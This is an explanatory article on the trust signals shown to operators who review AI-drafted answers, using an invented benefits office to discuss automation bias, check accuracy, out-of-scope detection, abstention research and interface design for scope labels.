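# Trust signals for people who oversee AI answers: scope, provenance, and rule-based versus model-judged checks

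## What trust signals tell an operator

A trust signal is any mark, label or panel beside an AI system's answer that helps the reader judge how far to rely on it. Examples include a "within scope" badge, a link to a source document, a digital signature and a green tick from an automatic check. Trust signals matter most to operators, who review AI answers before they reach someone else and decide whether to accept, correct, reject or pass them on. An operator might be an adviser who forwards an answer to a client or a clerk who approves a letter. Ticks that look the same can come from entirely different processes, so an operator needs to know what produced a tick and how often it is wrong to judge what it is worth.

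### A benefits office with 400 documents

Suppose a public benefits office has 400 policy documents (manuals, rate tables, circulars, and notices that amend other notices). An AI assistant uses them to draft a reply to each claimant's question, and an operator approves each draft before the office sends it.

The office is invented, but similar ones exist. Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises people on matters such as debt, housing and benefits, uses a tool named Caddy. As Stanford Law School describes it, an adviser puts a client's question to Caddy, which searches only trusted sources and drafts a response with links. A supervisor then edits the draft and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. *Introducing Caddy*, the builders' documentation, says that if the supervisor turns a response down, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments. *Caddy*, the UK government's archived page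 on the tool, reports that in early results from a randomized trial, 80% of responses were good enough to go to advisers unrevised, which left supervisors to revise or reject the rest.

Suppose a claimant writes to the invented office that her brother gave her $300 in cash, and asks whether she has to report it. The assistant drafts the reply "No, gifts from family are not income." Three marks appear beside the draft: "Within scope", a link to the income manual, and "Checks passed". The draft is wrong, at least if the office follows the rules of SNAP, the US food-assistance program. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) uses a cash gift from a relative as an example of what caseworkers get asked about. The gift counts as income, and chatbots usually get this right, but not always.

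The operator wants to know whether the draft was within scope, where it came from and what checked it. Scope means the subjects, documents and dates that the office wants the assistant to answer from and has equipped it for. The draft was within scope, since the manuals cover income reporting at length. It came from the income manual, and the link opens a real page, but that page deals with gifts of goods such as groceries. A program confirmed that the cited document is one of the 400. All three green marks are accurate, but an operator who takes them to mean "this answer is right" will still send the claimant bad advice.

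### How the draft gets written and checked

The assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. This procedure doesn't look up facts, and wrong sentences come out as fluent as correct ones.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to base its drafts on the office's own rules. Software splits the 400 documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, the system finds the handful of passages closest to it in wording or meaning. It then gives the model the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages, and the model writes the draft.

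Errors can still get in at several points. The search can fetch the wrong passage, as it did with the gifts of groceries, or one that a later circular has replaced. The draft can also depart from the right passage even when that passage is in the model's input. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers this last case with a "groundedness" criterion, which requires answers from the British government's assistant to follow the retrieved text strictly. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the search retrieved the wrong text. Nava, a US company that makes a RAG chatbot for benefits caseworkers, advertises pre-vetted sources, direct citations and guardrails that prevent hallucinations (plausible but false output). Its chatbot answered 85% of Gosciak and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly.

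Developers also use language models as judges to check answers. They give a second model the question, the passages and the draft, and ask for a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported". The verdict is generated text, like the draft, and can go wrong in its own ways. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change a model judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the underlying evidence. The check in the cash-gift example instead used a fixed rule, whether the document is on the list, which gives the same result every time. On many screens, either check would appear as a tick.

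### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior. For the benefits operator, trust is what she believes about the assistant, and reliance is which button she presses. Her reliance often doesn't match her trust. She may approve a draft she half doubts because forty are in the queue, or rewrite a draft from an assistant she trusts because she knows the rule by heart. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the other factors that affect reliance. A survey of operators' trust in the assistant is therefore weak evidence about what they approve.

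Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide a person's response to an AI answer into finer steps. The person may become skeptical of the answer, try to verify it, succeed or fail, and then act on the result or not. Nearly all the studies they review measure reliance, and few measure the steps before it. A log of approvals has the same gap, because it does not show whether the operator ever opened the source link.

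Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the general versions of these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

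In one experiment, Gosciak and colleagues found that people both accepted wrong AI suggestions and rejected correct ones. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 worked without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored about 76%. But a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by two-thirds, so caseworkers were accepting errors that many of them would have avoided alone. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right, though they would have scored 100% by copying every suggestion.

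Making these caseworkers more trusting across the board would help with the hard questions but hurt with the easy ones. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and resolution as how finely that trust separates better performance from worse. An operator who correctly believes that nine drafts in ten are right has good calibration but may still not know which drafts are wrong. A trust signal is supposed to improve resolution, so that she accepts more of the right drafts and fewer of the wrong ones.

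### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments up to that time and describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad output, as when the operator approves the cash-gift draft because the assistant wrote it and the marks are green. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm, as when the operator overlooks an expired rate table because no flag appeared. Both experts and novices made these errors, and the review concludes that training and instructions do not prevent them. Complacency, a related problem in which people monitor the automation less closely, arises when several tasks compete for their attention, as they normally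 do in a benefits office.

The review is older than language models, but the pattern persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they thought more favorably of AI. On many approval screens, approving takes one click, while correcting means finding the manual and rewriting the reply. According to the same report, the size of the bias varies with task, interface and accountability, so the 2010 review's conclusion about training is no reason to give up on redesigning the screen.

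*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public on an identification task. In both groups, people discounted correct AI advice (under-reliance) more often than they followed incorrect advice. However, participants made their own identification before seeing the advice, and the study counted how often contrary advice changed their minds. The benefits operator usually sees the draft before she has formed any view, which probably makes a wrong draft harder to resist. The study also measured only errors of commission.

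Trust signals are also a form of automation, so an operator can rely too much on a green tick, just as she can on the AI's draft. The tick may do more harm than the draft if she takes it to mean she can stop reading.

### A trust signal as a diagnostic test

How much an operator should lean on a tick is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is that of a medical test. Here the "disease" is a wrong answer. Three quantities go in:

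- *s*, the share of wrong answers that the check flags (sensitivity, in medicine);
- *p*, the share of right answers that it passes (specificity);
- *w*, the share of drafts that are wrong before any check (the base rate).

The operator looking at a tick wants a fourth quantity, the chance that a passed answer is still wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{w(1-s)}{w(1-s) + (1-w)p}$$

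If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a check that flags 80% of the wrong drafts and passes 90% of the right ones will flag 170 drafts, of which 80 (47%) are wrong and 90 are right. More than half of its flags are false alarms, even though it passes most of the right drafts. Of the 830 drafts it passes, 20 (2.4%) are wrong.

The figure for passed drafts needs a baseline. Nearly 98% of passed answers are right, but 90% of all answers were right before the check ran. A worthless check that passed drafts at random would therefore still show about 90%.

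If the check stays the same and only the quality of the drafts changes, both figures move a long way:

| Drafts wrong before the check | Passed | Wrong among the passed | Flagged | Wrong among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 886 | 4 (0.5%) | 114 | 16 (14%) |
| 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 830 | 20 (2.4%) | 170 | 80 (47%) |
| 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 690 | 60 (8.7%) | 310 | 240 (77%) |

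In every row, a pass divides the odds that a draft is wrong by 4.5, and a flag multiplies them by 8. The final odds also depend on the odds before the check, so about 1 in 220 passed drafts is wrong in the top row and about 1 in 12 in the bottom row.

The lower two rows are realistic. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, but notes that "inaccurate" answers often addressed only part of the question. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which grades general-purpose models on SNAP questions against rubrics that policy experts validated, the best model scored 76.93% in October 2026 and most of the others scored below 70%. Those models could search the web but did not have an office's own documents, so a good RAG assistant may well do better. The 2% row represents a system more accurate than any of these.

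In the top row, where only 2% of drafts are wrong, six flags in seven are false alarms, and an operator who keeps finding nothing wrong will stop looking. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly sound for nothing. For the benefits office, this means that flags lose credibility as the assistant improves, even though the check has not changed.

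By the same arithmetic, a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" does little when it appears under every draft. It flags right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed.

An office can rarely find *s*, *p* and *w* on a vendor's page. To estimate them, it has to have experts grade a sample of its own drafts. The sample has to include drafts that passed the check, because grading only the flagged ones won't show how many errors the check missed. The rates also differ by subject. In Vals AI's tests, the average score was 66% on student eligibility and 55% on income, so a tick on an income answer probably deserves less confidence than a tick on a student eligibility answer.

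The effect of the check depends on how the operator uses it. Suppose, with made-up rates, that an operator who reads every draft catches 60% of the errors, so 40 of 100 wrong drafts go out. The check flags 80 of the 100 wrong drafts and passes the other 20. If she reads the flagged drafts as before but sends the passed ones unread, she misses 32 of the flagged errors and all 20 of the passed ones, so 52 wrong answers go out, more than without the check. If the flags make her read more carefully, so that she catches 90% of the flagged errors, and she still reads the passed drafts as before, 16 go out.

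## How a system detects that a question is outside its knowledge

The "Within scope" mark beside the cash-gift draft means that a program classified the question as one the assistant could answer. Such programs test different things in different systems, partly because "out of scope" can mean four different things.

The office may not want the assistant to handle the subject. If a claimant asks for help with a divorce, the assistant should send her elsewhere, even if one of the 400 documents mentions divorce.

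The documents may not contain the answer even when a question's subject is within the system's scope. For example, a claimant may ask whether the Elm Street branch opens on Saturdays when no manual or circular lists opening hours.

The fact may be newer than the documents. For example, benefit rates may have gone up on October 1 while the assistant's index still holds last year's table. This is worse than having no table, because the search finds one and the model can copy a precise but outdated figure from it.

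Lastly, the model may be unable to produce the right answer from memory. This shouldn't matter much in a RAG system, but in practice models often fill gaps in the retrieved passages from memory, sometimes correctly.

Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer because it lacks the evidence or because the question is outside its assigned scope. None of the detectors below covers all four limits.

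### A topic filter before the search

The simplest detector checks the question before the system searches for an answer. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes one used at the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive's US team built a chatbot that uses the archive's documentation to answer questions from researchers who submit structures. A small language model first labels each incoming message on-topic or off-topic. The chatbot accepts greetings and questions about depositing structures, validation reports, data formats, archive policy and structural biology methods. It refuses sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam.

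The filter receives only the message, so it cannot determine whether the documentation contains the answer. Its permitted topics include structural biology methods, but Chithari and colleagues note that users may ask about experimental techniques outside the deposition process, which the documentation may not cover. Such questions pass the filter, so the system then relies on a second safeguard, an instruction for the answering model to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient and direct the user to a feedback form.

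At the benefits office, this kind of filter would block the divorce question and pass the ones about Saturday opening and the October rates. If the "Within scope" mark were based on this filter alone, it would mean only that the question is about benefits.

### A threshold on retrieval scores

A RAG system already computes a similarity score that looks like a scope test. An encoder (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector) gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The search ranks passages by their similarity score, which measures how closely their vectors match the question's. A developer can set a cut-off and have the assistant abstain when even the best passage scores below it.

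Cut-offs of this sort need careful tuning. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that a laboratory can run over its own collection of papers. Munin drops search results from outside the collection if they score below 0.62. The developers chose that figure after looking at 30 real candidates, whose scores all fell in a narrow band between about 0.57 and 0.77. They warn that a group with a different encoder or in a different field has to find its own cut-off.

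A bigger problem is that similarity measures whether a passage shares the question's topic, not whether it answers the question. The page on gifts of groceries probably scores very well for a question about a gift of cash.

The closest evidence on how well similarity can identify out-of-scope questions comes from women's health. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that had to separate questions about obstetrics and gynaecology from other questions. The easy out-of-scope questions came from a general medical exam set and a general reading-comprehension set. To make hard ones, the researchers had a language model replace the terms in an in-scope question with those of another specialty, such as "uterus" with "prostate", while keeping the structure and intent.

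One of the detectors scored each question by its similarity to the nearest in-scope questions. A retrieval threshold works on the same idea but compares the question with passages. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen out-of-scope question as more likely to be out of scope than a randomly chosen in-scope question, so random guessing would give 0.5. The nearest-neighbour detector's reported AUROC was 0.998 on the easy out-of-scope questions and 0.855 on the hard ones.

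The result was much worse with an actual cut-off. The researchers fixed each cut-off on validation data and measured the average of two error rates, wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing. For nearest-neighbour similarity, this average rose from 1.5% on easy out-of-scope questions to over 42% on hard ones, close to the 50% that guessing would give. An AUROC of 0.855 guarantees that some cut-off would have kept the average below 27%, so the scores still held useful information, but the cut-off was in the wrong place for hard questions. An office that tunes its cut-off on obviously irrelevant questions should expect the same problem with hard ones.

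### Why questions near the boundary are the hard ones

A question just outside the system's knowledge has the same form and most of the same words as questions the system can answer, so its vector is close to theirs. The search then returns passages that look relevant, and the model writes a fluent draft from them. Suppose the office's documents cover SNAP but not Medicaid (public health insurance), and a claimant asks how a new job will affect her Medicaid. The manuals explain how a new job affects SNAP, so the draft will probably cite one of those pages and read like the other drafts in the queue.

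The operator most needs help with questions that are hard to recognize as out of scope. She would notice that a draft about divorce was out of scope even without a mark on the screen, so a detector that catches only such obvious cases helps her little.

Shankar and colleagues built a detector for out-of-scope questions that are hard to recognize. A small neural network converts the question's vector into a single number, called the energy. Training lowers the energy for in-scope questions and raises it for out-of-scope ones, and the system abstains when the energy is high. On the hard out-of-scope questions, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with about 0.95 for an ordinary softmax classifier. When the cut-off was set so that each detector classified 95% of one group correctly, the energy score misclassified 23.5% of the other group and the softmax classifier about a third.

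The gain over the ordinary classifier is real but modest, and the training examples seem to matter more than the type of score. Detectors trained only on easy outsiders had an AUROC as low as 0.577 on the hard ones, and those trained only on hard outsiders fell below 0.80 on the easy ones. The comparison also favours both trained detectors, because the nearest-neighbour method had no training on outsiders, while the hard outsiders in training and testing were made by the same word-swapping procedure. Real near-boundary questions will be more varied than those.

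An energy score is computed from the question alone, so even a perfect one can't show whether the index contains the answer. For example, it can classify a question as obstetric without showing whether the indexed guidelines include the requested dose.

### Testing whether the passages suffice

A detector has to read the retrieved passages to catch a fact that is absent from the documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines what it should test for. A question *Q* with retrieved passages *C* has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the passage says that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context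 becomes sufficient.

The test takes the question and the passages and returns yes or no. It doesn't need the correct answer or a draft, so a system can run it before writing anything. The cash-gift question should fail because a page about groceries doesn't establish what happens with cash.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to apply the definition, so their method has the general weaknesses of model verdicts. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 87% without the example. Because the sample is small, the 93% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 87% to 96%.

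A system that abstains whenever the test finds the context insufficient would withhold many right answers, because models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even in those cases. Some of these questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from memory. Losing these answers may be acceptable for a benefits office, where the operator can't check a right answer that no retrieved document supports, but it matters more for a general-purpose assistant.

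Joren and colleagues therefore used the yes-or-no sufficiency verdict together with the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model combined the two into one score, and the system abstained when the score fell below a chosen cut-off. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The gain was largest on the HotpotQA dataset. For the Gemma model on the hardest dataset, the sufficiency verdict added nothing to the confidence estimate. These are all 2024 models, so the exact rates are out of date.

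A test result showing that the context is sufficient doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Models given sufficient context still gave wrong answers, usually more often than they abstained.

### Outdated documents

The sufficiency test cannot detect that a fact is newer than the documents. It checks whether the passages support a plausible answer, and by design that answer can be false. For example, last year's rate table gives a plausible answer to a question about this year's rate. A topic filter or a similarity score will not catch this problem either.

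There is little evidence on how outdated sources affect a system's ability to recognize questions it can't answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ran six models once with a 2025 copy of Wikipedia and once with a 2018 copy. With the older copy, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 71.1%, and correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 50.2% to 47.9%. But they did not choose the questions specifically to cover facts that changed between 2018 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how a system would perform in an office whose rates change every October.

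Record-keeping is probably more useful here than any model. The Protein Data Bank's chatbot keeps its index current by comparing a fingerprint of each documentation file with a stored list and rebuilding the index when a file changes. This doesn't help with a rule that nobody has written into a file yet. An office could also record when each document takes effect and expires, and have a fixed rule compare those dates with the date in the question.

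### Training the model to abstain

The detectors described so far are separate from the model that writes the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, train that model itself. They argue that ordinary question-answering training leads models to guess when evidence is missing, because every training example has an answer as its target and guessing is not penalized.

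Their method shows the model each training question with three different sets of passages. One set, *C⁺*, contains the documents that support the right answer. Another, *C^±*, contains those documents plus distractors, which are passages related to the question that don't support the answer. The last, *C⁰*, contains only the distractors. The target is the right answer *g* for *C⁺* and *C^±*, and the fixed reply *a₀*, "Insufficient information.", for *C⁰*. Training minimizes

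$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(g; C^{+}) + \alpha\,\ell(g; C^{\pm}) + \gamma\,\ell(a_0; C^{0})$$

where ℓ is the penalty for giving the target reply a low probability, and the weights are α = 1 and γ = 0.5. The middle term keeps the model from learning to refuse whenever passages disagree. Dropping the last term gives the ordinary training that serves as the comparison.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,147 such triplets and tested it on 863 new questions, each with and without its supporting documents. Without the documents, the model with ordinary training answered every question, while the model trained with the extra term answered none. With the documents, both answered 66.1% of the questions correctly. In two models from other developers, the extra term also reduced the share of questions answered without documents from 100% to 0%.

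When the untrained model was only instructed to abstain, it still answered 33% of unsupported questions on average, and 99.6% on a set of trivia questions, where it is most likely to have memorized an answer. When the researchers replaced the distractors in *C⁰* with passages about unrelated subjects, the trained model still answered 67% of unsupported questions. As with the energy score, training on examples that are clearly out of scope doesn't teach a model to handle those that are only slightly out of scope.

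The 0% applies only when the search returns none of the supporting documents. When the researchers left in only one of the supporting documents that the answer required, the model answered 83% of the time. Benefits questions often require more than one document. For example, whether a student's wages affect her household's benefits may depend on both the student rules and the income rules, and a search can easily find only one of them. Based on these results, the model would usually answer anyway.

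Other researchers train models to abstain from questions they can't answer from their own knowledge, without documents. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) first sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly. They then fit a line between the two groups in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. The groups separate cleanly far from the line but overlap near it, partly because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. An and colleagues call this overlap the gray zone. They train the model only on the quarter of the examples farthest from the line, using "I don't know" as the target answer for questions on the unknown side.

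The improvement was small. On a 100-point scale that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones, the Llama 3 model scored 77.1 on trivia questions, up from 74.4 under a standard method. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for language models, it scored 30.7, up from 25.4. Users can also still ask gray-zone questions even if those questions are removed from the training data.

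### Agents that search and write in turns

A sufficiency test has to run after the search ends and before the writing begins. The basic RAG assistant in the benefits office has such a point, but an agent, a system in which the model itself decides when to search, read and write, does not. Fischer and colleagues make this point about Munin, which typically makes between five and ten tool calls per question. If the passages are insufficient after the first search, the agent may need to search again rather than abstain. By the time the last search ends, it may already have drawn conclusions from earlier ones.

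Whenever Munin reads a paper, its reading tool must quote the sentence that supports its answer or return "not found". The tool has separate codes for other failures. "Out of scope" means that the paper is in the collection but outside the part the user chose to search. Other codes mark a file that the software can't read or a reference that matches several papers. Only "not found" is evidence about what the paper contains. The other codes describe problems that someone can fix. Even with the quotation rule, the tool quoted a real sentence but misread it in roughly 9% of positive answers.

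To test abstention, Fischer and colleagues asked 50 questions twice with internet access switched off, once with the full collection and once after removing the papers that held the answers. After the removal, the three models abstained on 28 of 32, 24 of 27 and 16 of 20 of the questions each had previously answered correctly, or 80% to 89%. Together they gave only four wrong answers. The samples are small, but the design is good, and an office could copy it by removing a circular from the collection and asking about it.

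The same system also declined to answer many questions that it could have answered. On a larger set of 199 questions whose source papers were all in the collection, the three models abstained on 25% to 38%, again without internet access.

### Searching and reasoning can weaken abstention

Giving a model a search tool can make it less likely to abstain when it should. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable because they asked about the future, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary detail (such as whether "the capital of Georgia" means the country's or the US state's). With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

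Most of that average drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. So the effect looks modest for most models but occasionally severe.

In other experiments, results differ even on whether retrieval makes a model abstain more or less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, though some of that drop is proper because retrieval supplied answers. Fischer and colleagues found the opposite effect when they gave models five retrieved documents. One Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 4% to 50%, and its accuracy fell below its level without the documents. An office can't assume either pattern for its own assistant and has to test it with retrieval switched on.

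Xie and colleagues offer a plausible reason why models abstain less often. Models abstained less than 20% of the time when the search results for an unanswerable question contained only passages that seemed to support some answer, and about 90% of the time or more when the results contained only passages indicating that no answer exists. But such passages made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned, because people mostly write down what they know. Benefits manuals similarly set out rules and seldom mention that no rule exists.

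The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite a finding from AbstentionBench, a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, that training a model to reason at length degrades its abstention by roughly 24%. Raising the reasoning effort of a model already trained that way seems to matter much less. In tests by Xie and colleagues, o4-mini's correct abstention rate was 46.6% at low effort and 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions.

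Instructions help more here than they did with memorized trivia. When Xie and colleagues told six search-equipped models that abstaining was a valid response, correct abstention rose from 50% to 60%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

### Coverage against error

Any detector that puts out a score needs a cut-off, and the cut-off trades coverage (the share of questions that the system answers) against error. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 questions, of which 200 lie outside its documents, and tries two cut-offs:

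| Cut-off | Refused, of the 200 outside | Refused, of the 800 inside | Answered | Outside the documents, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 180 | 120 | 700 | 20 (2.9%) |
| Loose | 120 | 24 | 856 | 80 (9.3%) |

The strict cut-off blocks 60 more out-of-scope answers but needlessly refuses 96 more questions, or 1.6 needless refusals for each answer blocked. It is the better choice if an out-of-scope answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For letters to claimants it probably does, because after a needless refusal a clerk has to look up the rule, while a wrong letter can lead someone to lose benefits or have to repay money.

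The number of extra refusals for each out-of-scope answer prevented depends on how many questions fall outside the documents. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions did, and the detector flagged the same proportions of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, the strict cut-off would cause 7.6 extra refusals for each out-of-scope answer it prevented. An office that sets its cut-off using a test set full of out-of-scope questions will therefore make it too strict for ordinary use.

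The share of answers that are wrong can differ from 2.9%, the share that are out of scope, because some out-of-scope answers are right, as Joren and colleagues found, and some in-scope answers are wrong. If half of the out-of-scope answers and a tenth of the in-scope ones were wrong, the strict cut-off would leave 78 wrong answers among 700 (11%) and the loose one about 118 among 856 (14%). Most of the errors under either cut-off would then come from in-scope questions.

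Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of failure only by increasing the other, whereas a better system can make fewer errors while answering almost as many questions. One of Munin's models, working from memory alone, answered 96% of the 199 questions and got 60% of those answers wrong. With Munin's search and reading tools and internet access, it answered 92.5% and got 5.4% wrong.

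## How to show the limits of an answer's scope

A "Within scope" mark gives the benefits operator only a yes or no, but she needs to distinguish at least five situations. The draft may come from the office's documents. The question may be in scope even though the search found nothing to support an answer. Part of the draft may come from general knowledge the model learned in training. The question may be out of scope. Or the scope check may have crashed, so she can't tell whether the question is in scope.

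### Five states and what to do about each

Each state needs its own wording, because each one leads to different work:

| State | What the operator sees | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the documents | "From the income manual, page on gifts, in force since October 1." | Opens the page and compares it with the draft |
| In scope, no support found | "The search found no passage giving Saturday hours for Elm Street." | Phones the branch and reports the gap |
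| Partly from general knowledge | "No document found for this sentence." | Finds a source for the sentence or deletes it |
| Outside the remit | "This assistant does not handle divorce. No draft written." | Sends the standard referral letter |
| Scope not determined | "The scope check did not finish." | Reruns the check or treats the draft as unchecked |

The second and fourth rows have separate messages instead of a shared "can't answer" because the office can fix the first problem by adding a page of opening hours, but it doesn't want a page on divorce. The wording in the second row describes only what the search did. "The documents don't cover this" would be a stronger claim and sometimes false, since a search can miss a page that exists.

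The last state needs a visible mark because an operator can mistake a blank space for a pass. The first state needs a date because a draft copied from last year's rate table would also count as coming from the documents. Even with a date, the mark only shows the operator where to look, not that the draft is right, and the page on gifts of groceries would also have received it.

### A standing list of sources

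The display that takes the least time to read is a panel that stays the same for every draft. It might say, "Searches 400 manuals, rate tables and circulars. Newest document: September 12. Does not include Medicaid rules, branch details or claimants' files." At four words a second, this takes about five seconds to read, and the operator only has to reread it when it changes.

The date is probably the most useful part. An operator who sees "September 12" on October 3 knows to look up any new rate herself. The date of the last index update would be misleading, because software can rebuild an index overnight using only old rate tables. The exclusions help her catch a draft about Medicaid that cites a SNAP page.

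The list says nothing about the particular draft, including whether the search found the right document. In this respect it resembles a general warning, and the evidence on whether general warnings work is conflicting. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment suggesting that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective, but Blanchard and colleagues found general warnings to be the weakest intervention they reviewed. Unlike a general warning, a list of sources at least gives the operator something to compare with the question.

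### Why one label misleads on a mixed answer

Suppose the assistant now gets the cash-gift question right and drafts this letter:

1. Yes, you need to report the $300 from your brother.
2. A cash gift counts as income.
3. You can report it online, by phone or at any branch.
4. You have 30 days to report it.
5. We will write to you if your benefits change.

Four of the sentences come from the manuals. The search missed the circular on deadlines, so the model wrote sentence 4 from general knowledge. In this office the deadline is 10 days, and a claimant who follows the letter could report too late.

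The label "Answered from the documents" would be true of four of the five sentences and would encourage the operator to trust the fifth. "Contains general knowledge" would be accurate but wouldn't show her which sentence to check. If each sentence takes a minute to check, she could spend five minutes on a letter that needs one. "80% from the documents" wouldn't show her which sentence to check either, and she might read it as an 80% chance that the letter is right, when it is wrong.

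The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of coming from general knowledge, at least one such sentence appears in 23% of five-sentence drafts and 40% of ten-sentence drafts. Operators will soon stop paying attention to a warning that appears on 40% of drafts and mostly covers sentences that are fine.

The overseer can read a label on the whole answer in only about a second. This kind of label suits "outside the remit" and "scope not determined", because both apply to the whole question.

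### Marks on single sentences

A mark on sentence 4 would direct the operator straight to the deadline. Reading the mark takes a second or two, plus the time to check the sentence.

But even a single sentence can contain both sourced and unsourced details. The ChatGPT-written biographies in *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) averaged 7.5 sentences and 34 separate facts, or about 4.5 facts per sentence. If the draft had read "You have 30 days to report a cash gift online or by phone", marking the whole sentence would leave the operator to work out which detail lacked a source.

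Sentence marks also miss problems in how sentences relate to each other. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who use language models daily read long answers and highlighted whatever seemed uncertain. They highlighted words, sentences and passages, as well as relations between statements. One reader noticed that a text dated an observation to 1054 but later put the first detection in 1968. A check that takes each sentence separately could find a source for both statements and mark neither.

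The office also has to choose between marking the sentences with support and marking the ones without. Four green ticks beside the letter might make the operator less careful with the fifth sentence. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a related display, which highlights the facts an answer takes from the question. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers, but when the answer was wrong, they tended to convince people that it was right. This is a reason to mark only the unsupported sentences. But an unmarked sentence then has to mean "checked, and a source found", so the screen must show when the check didn't run.

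Mei and colleagues argue that a mark should also help the reader decide what to do. Their system ranks the doubtful points in a text, explains each one and offers possible responses. Eighteen people tried both this system and plain confidence cues, with a limited budget for checking a text before handing it on. With the fuller system, they checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload. The study was small, and it tested the ranking, explanations and responses only in combination, so it's unclear which of them helped. For sentence 4, a mark of this kind would read "No document found for this deadline. Search the circulars or delete the sentence."

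### Refusals that give a reason

When the assistant declines to draft anything and says only "I can't answer that", the operator has to work out why. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes a system that can answer, ask or abstain. It compares the facts a question requires with the facts available. If the user could supply a missing fact, the system asks for it. If no reply would help, it abstains and reports either that the documents don't cover the topic or that they cover it but lack the necessary detail.

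Baidya uses the question "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" to illustrate why a system needs to ask users for missing facts. The system finds the correct law and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of service. The user has worked for only 14 months, but the system never asked. The documents fully support the rule in the reply, so a sentence mark would not reveal the mistake.

In the benefits office, the three kinds of gap could produce these messages:

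- "The student rules depend on hours worked, and the claimant doesn't give hers. Ask her."
- "The documents mention the Elm Street branch, but the search found no opening hours."
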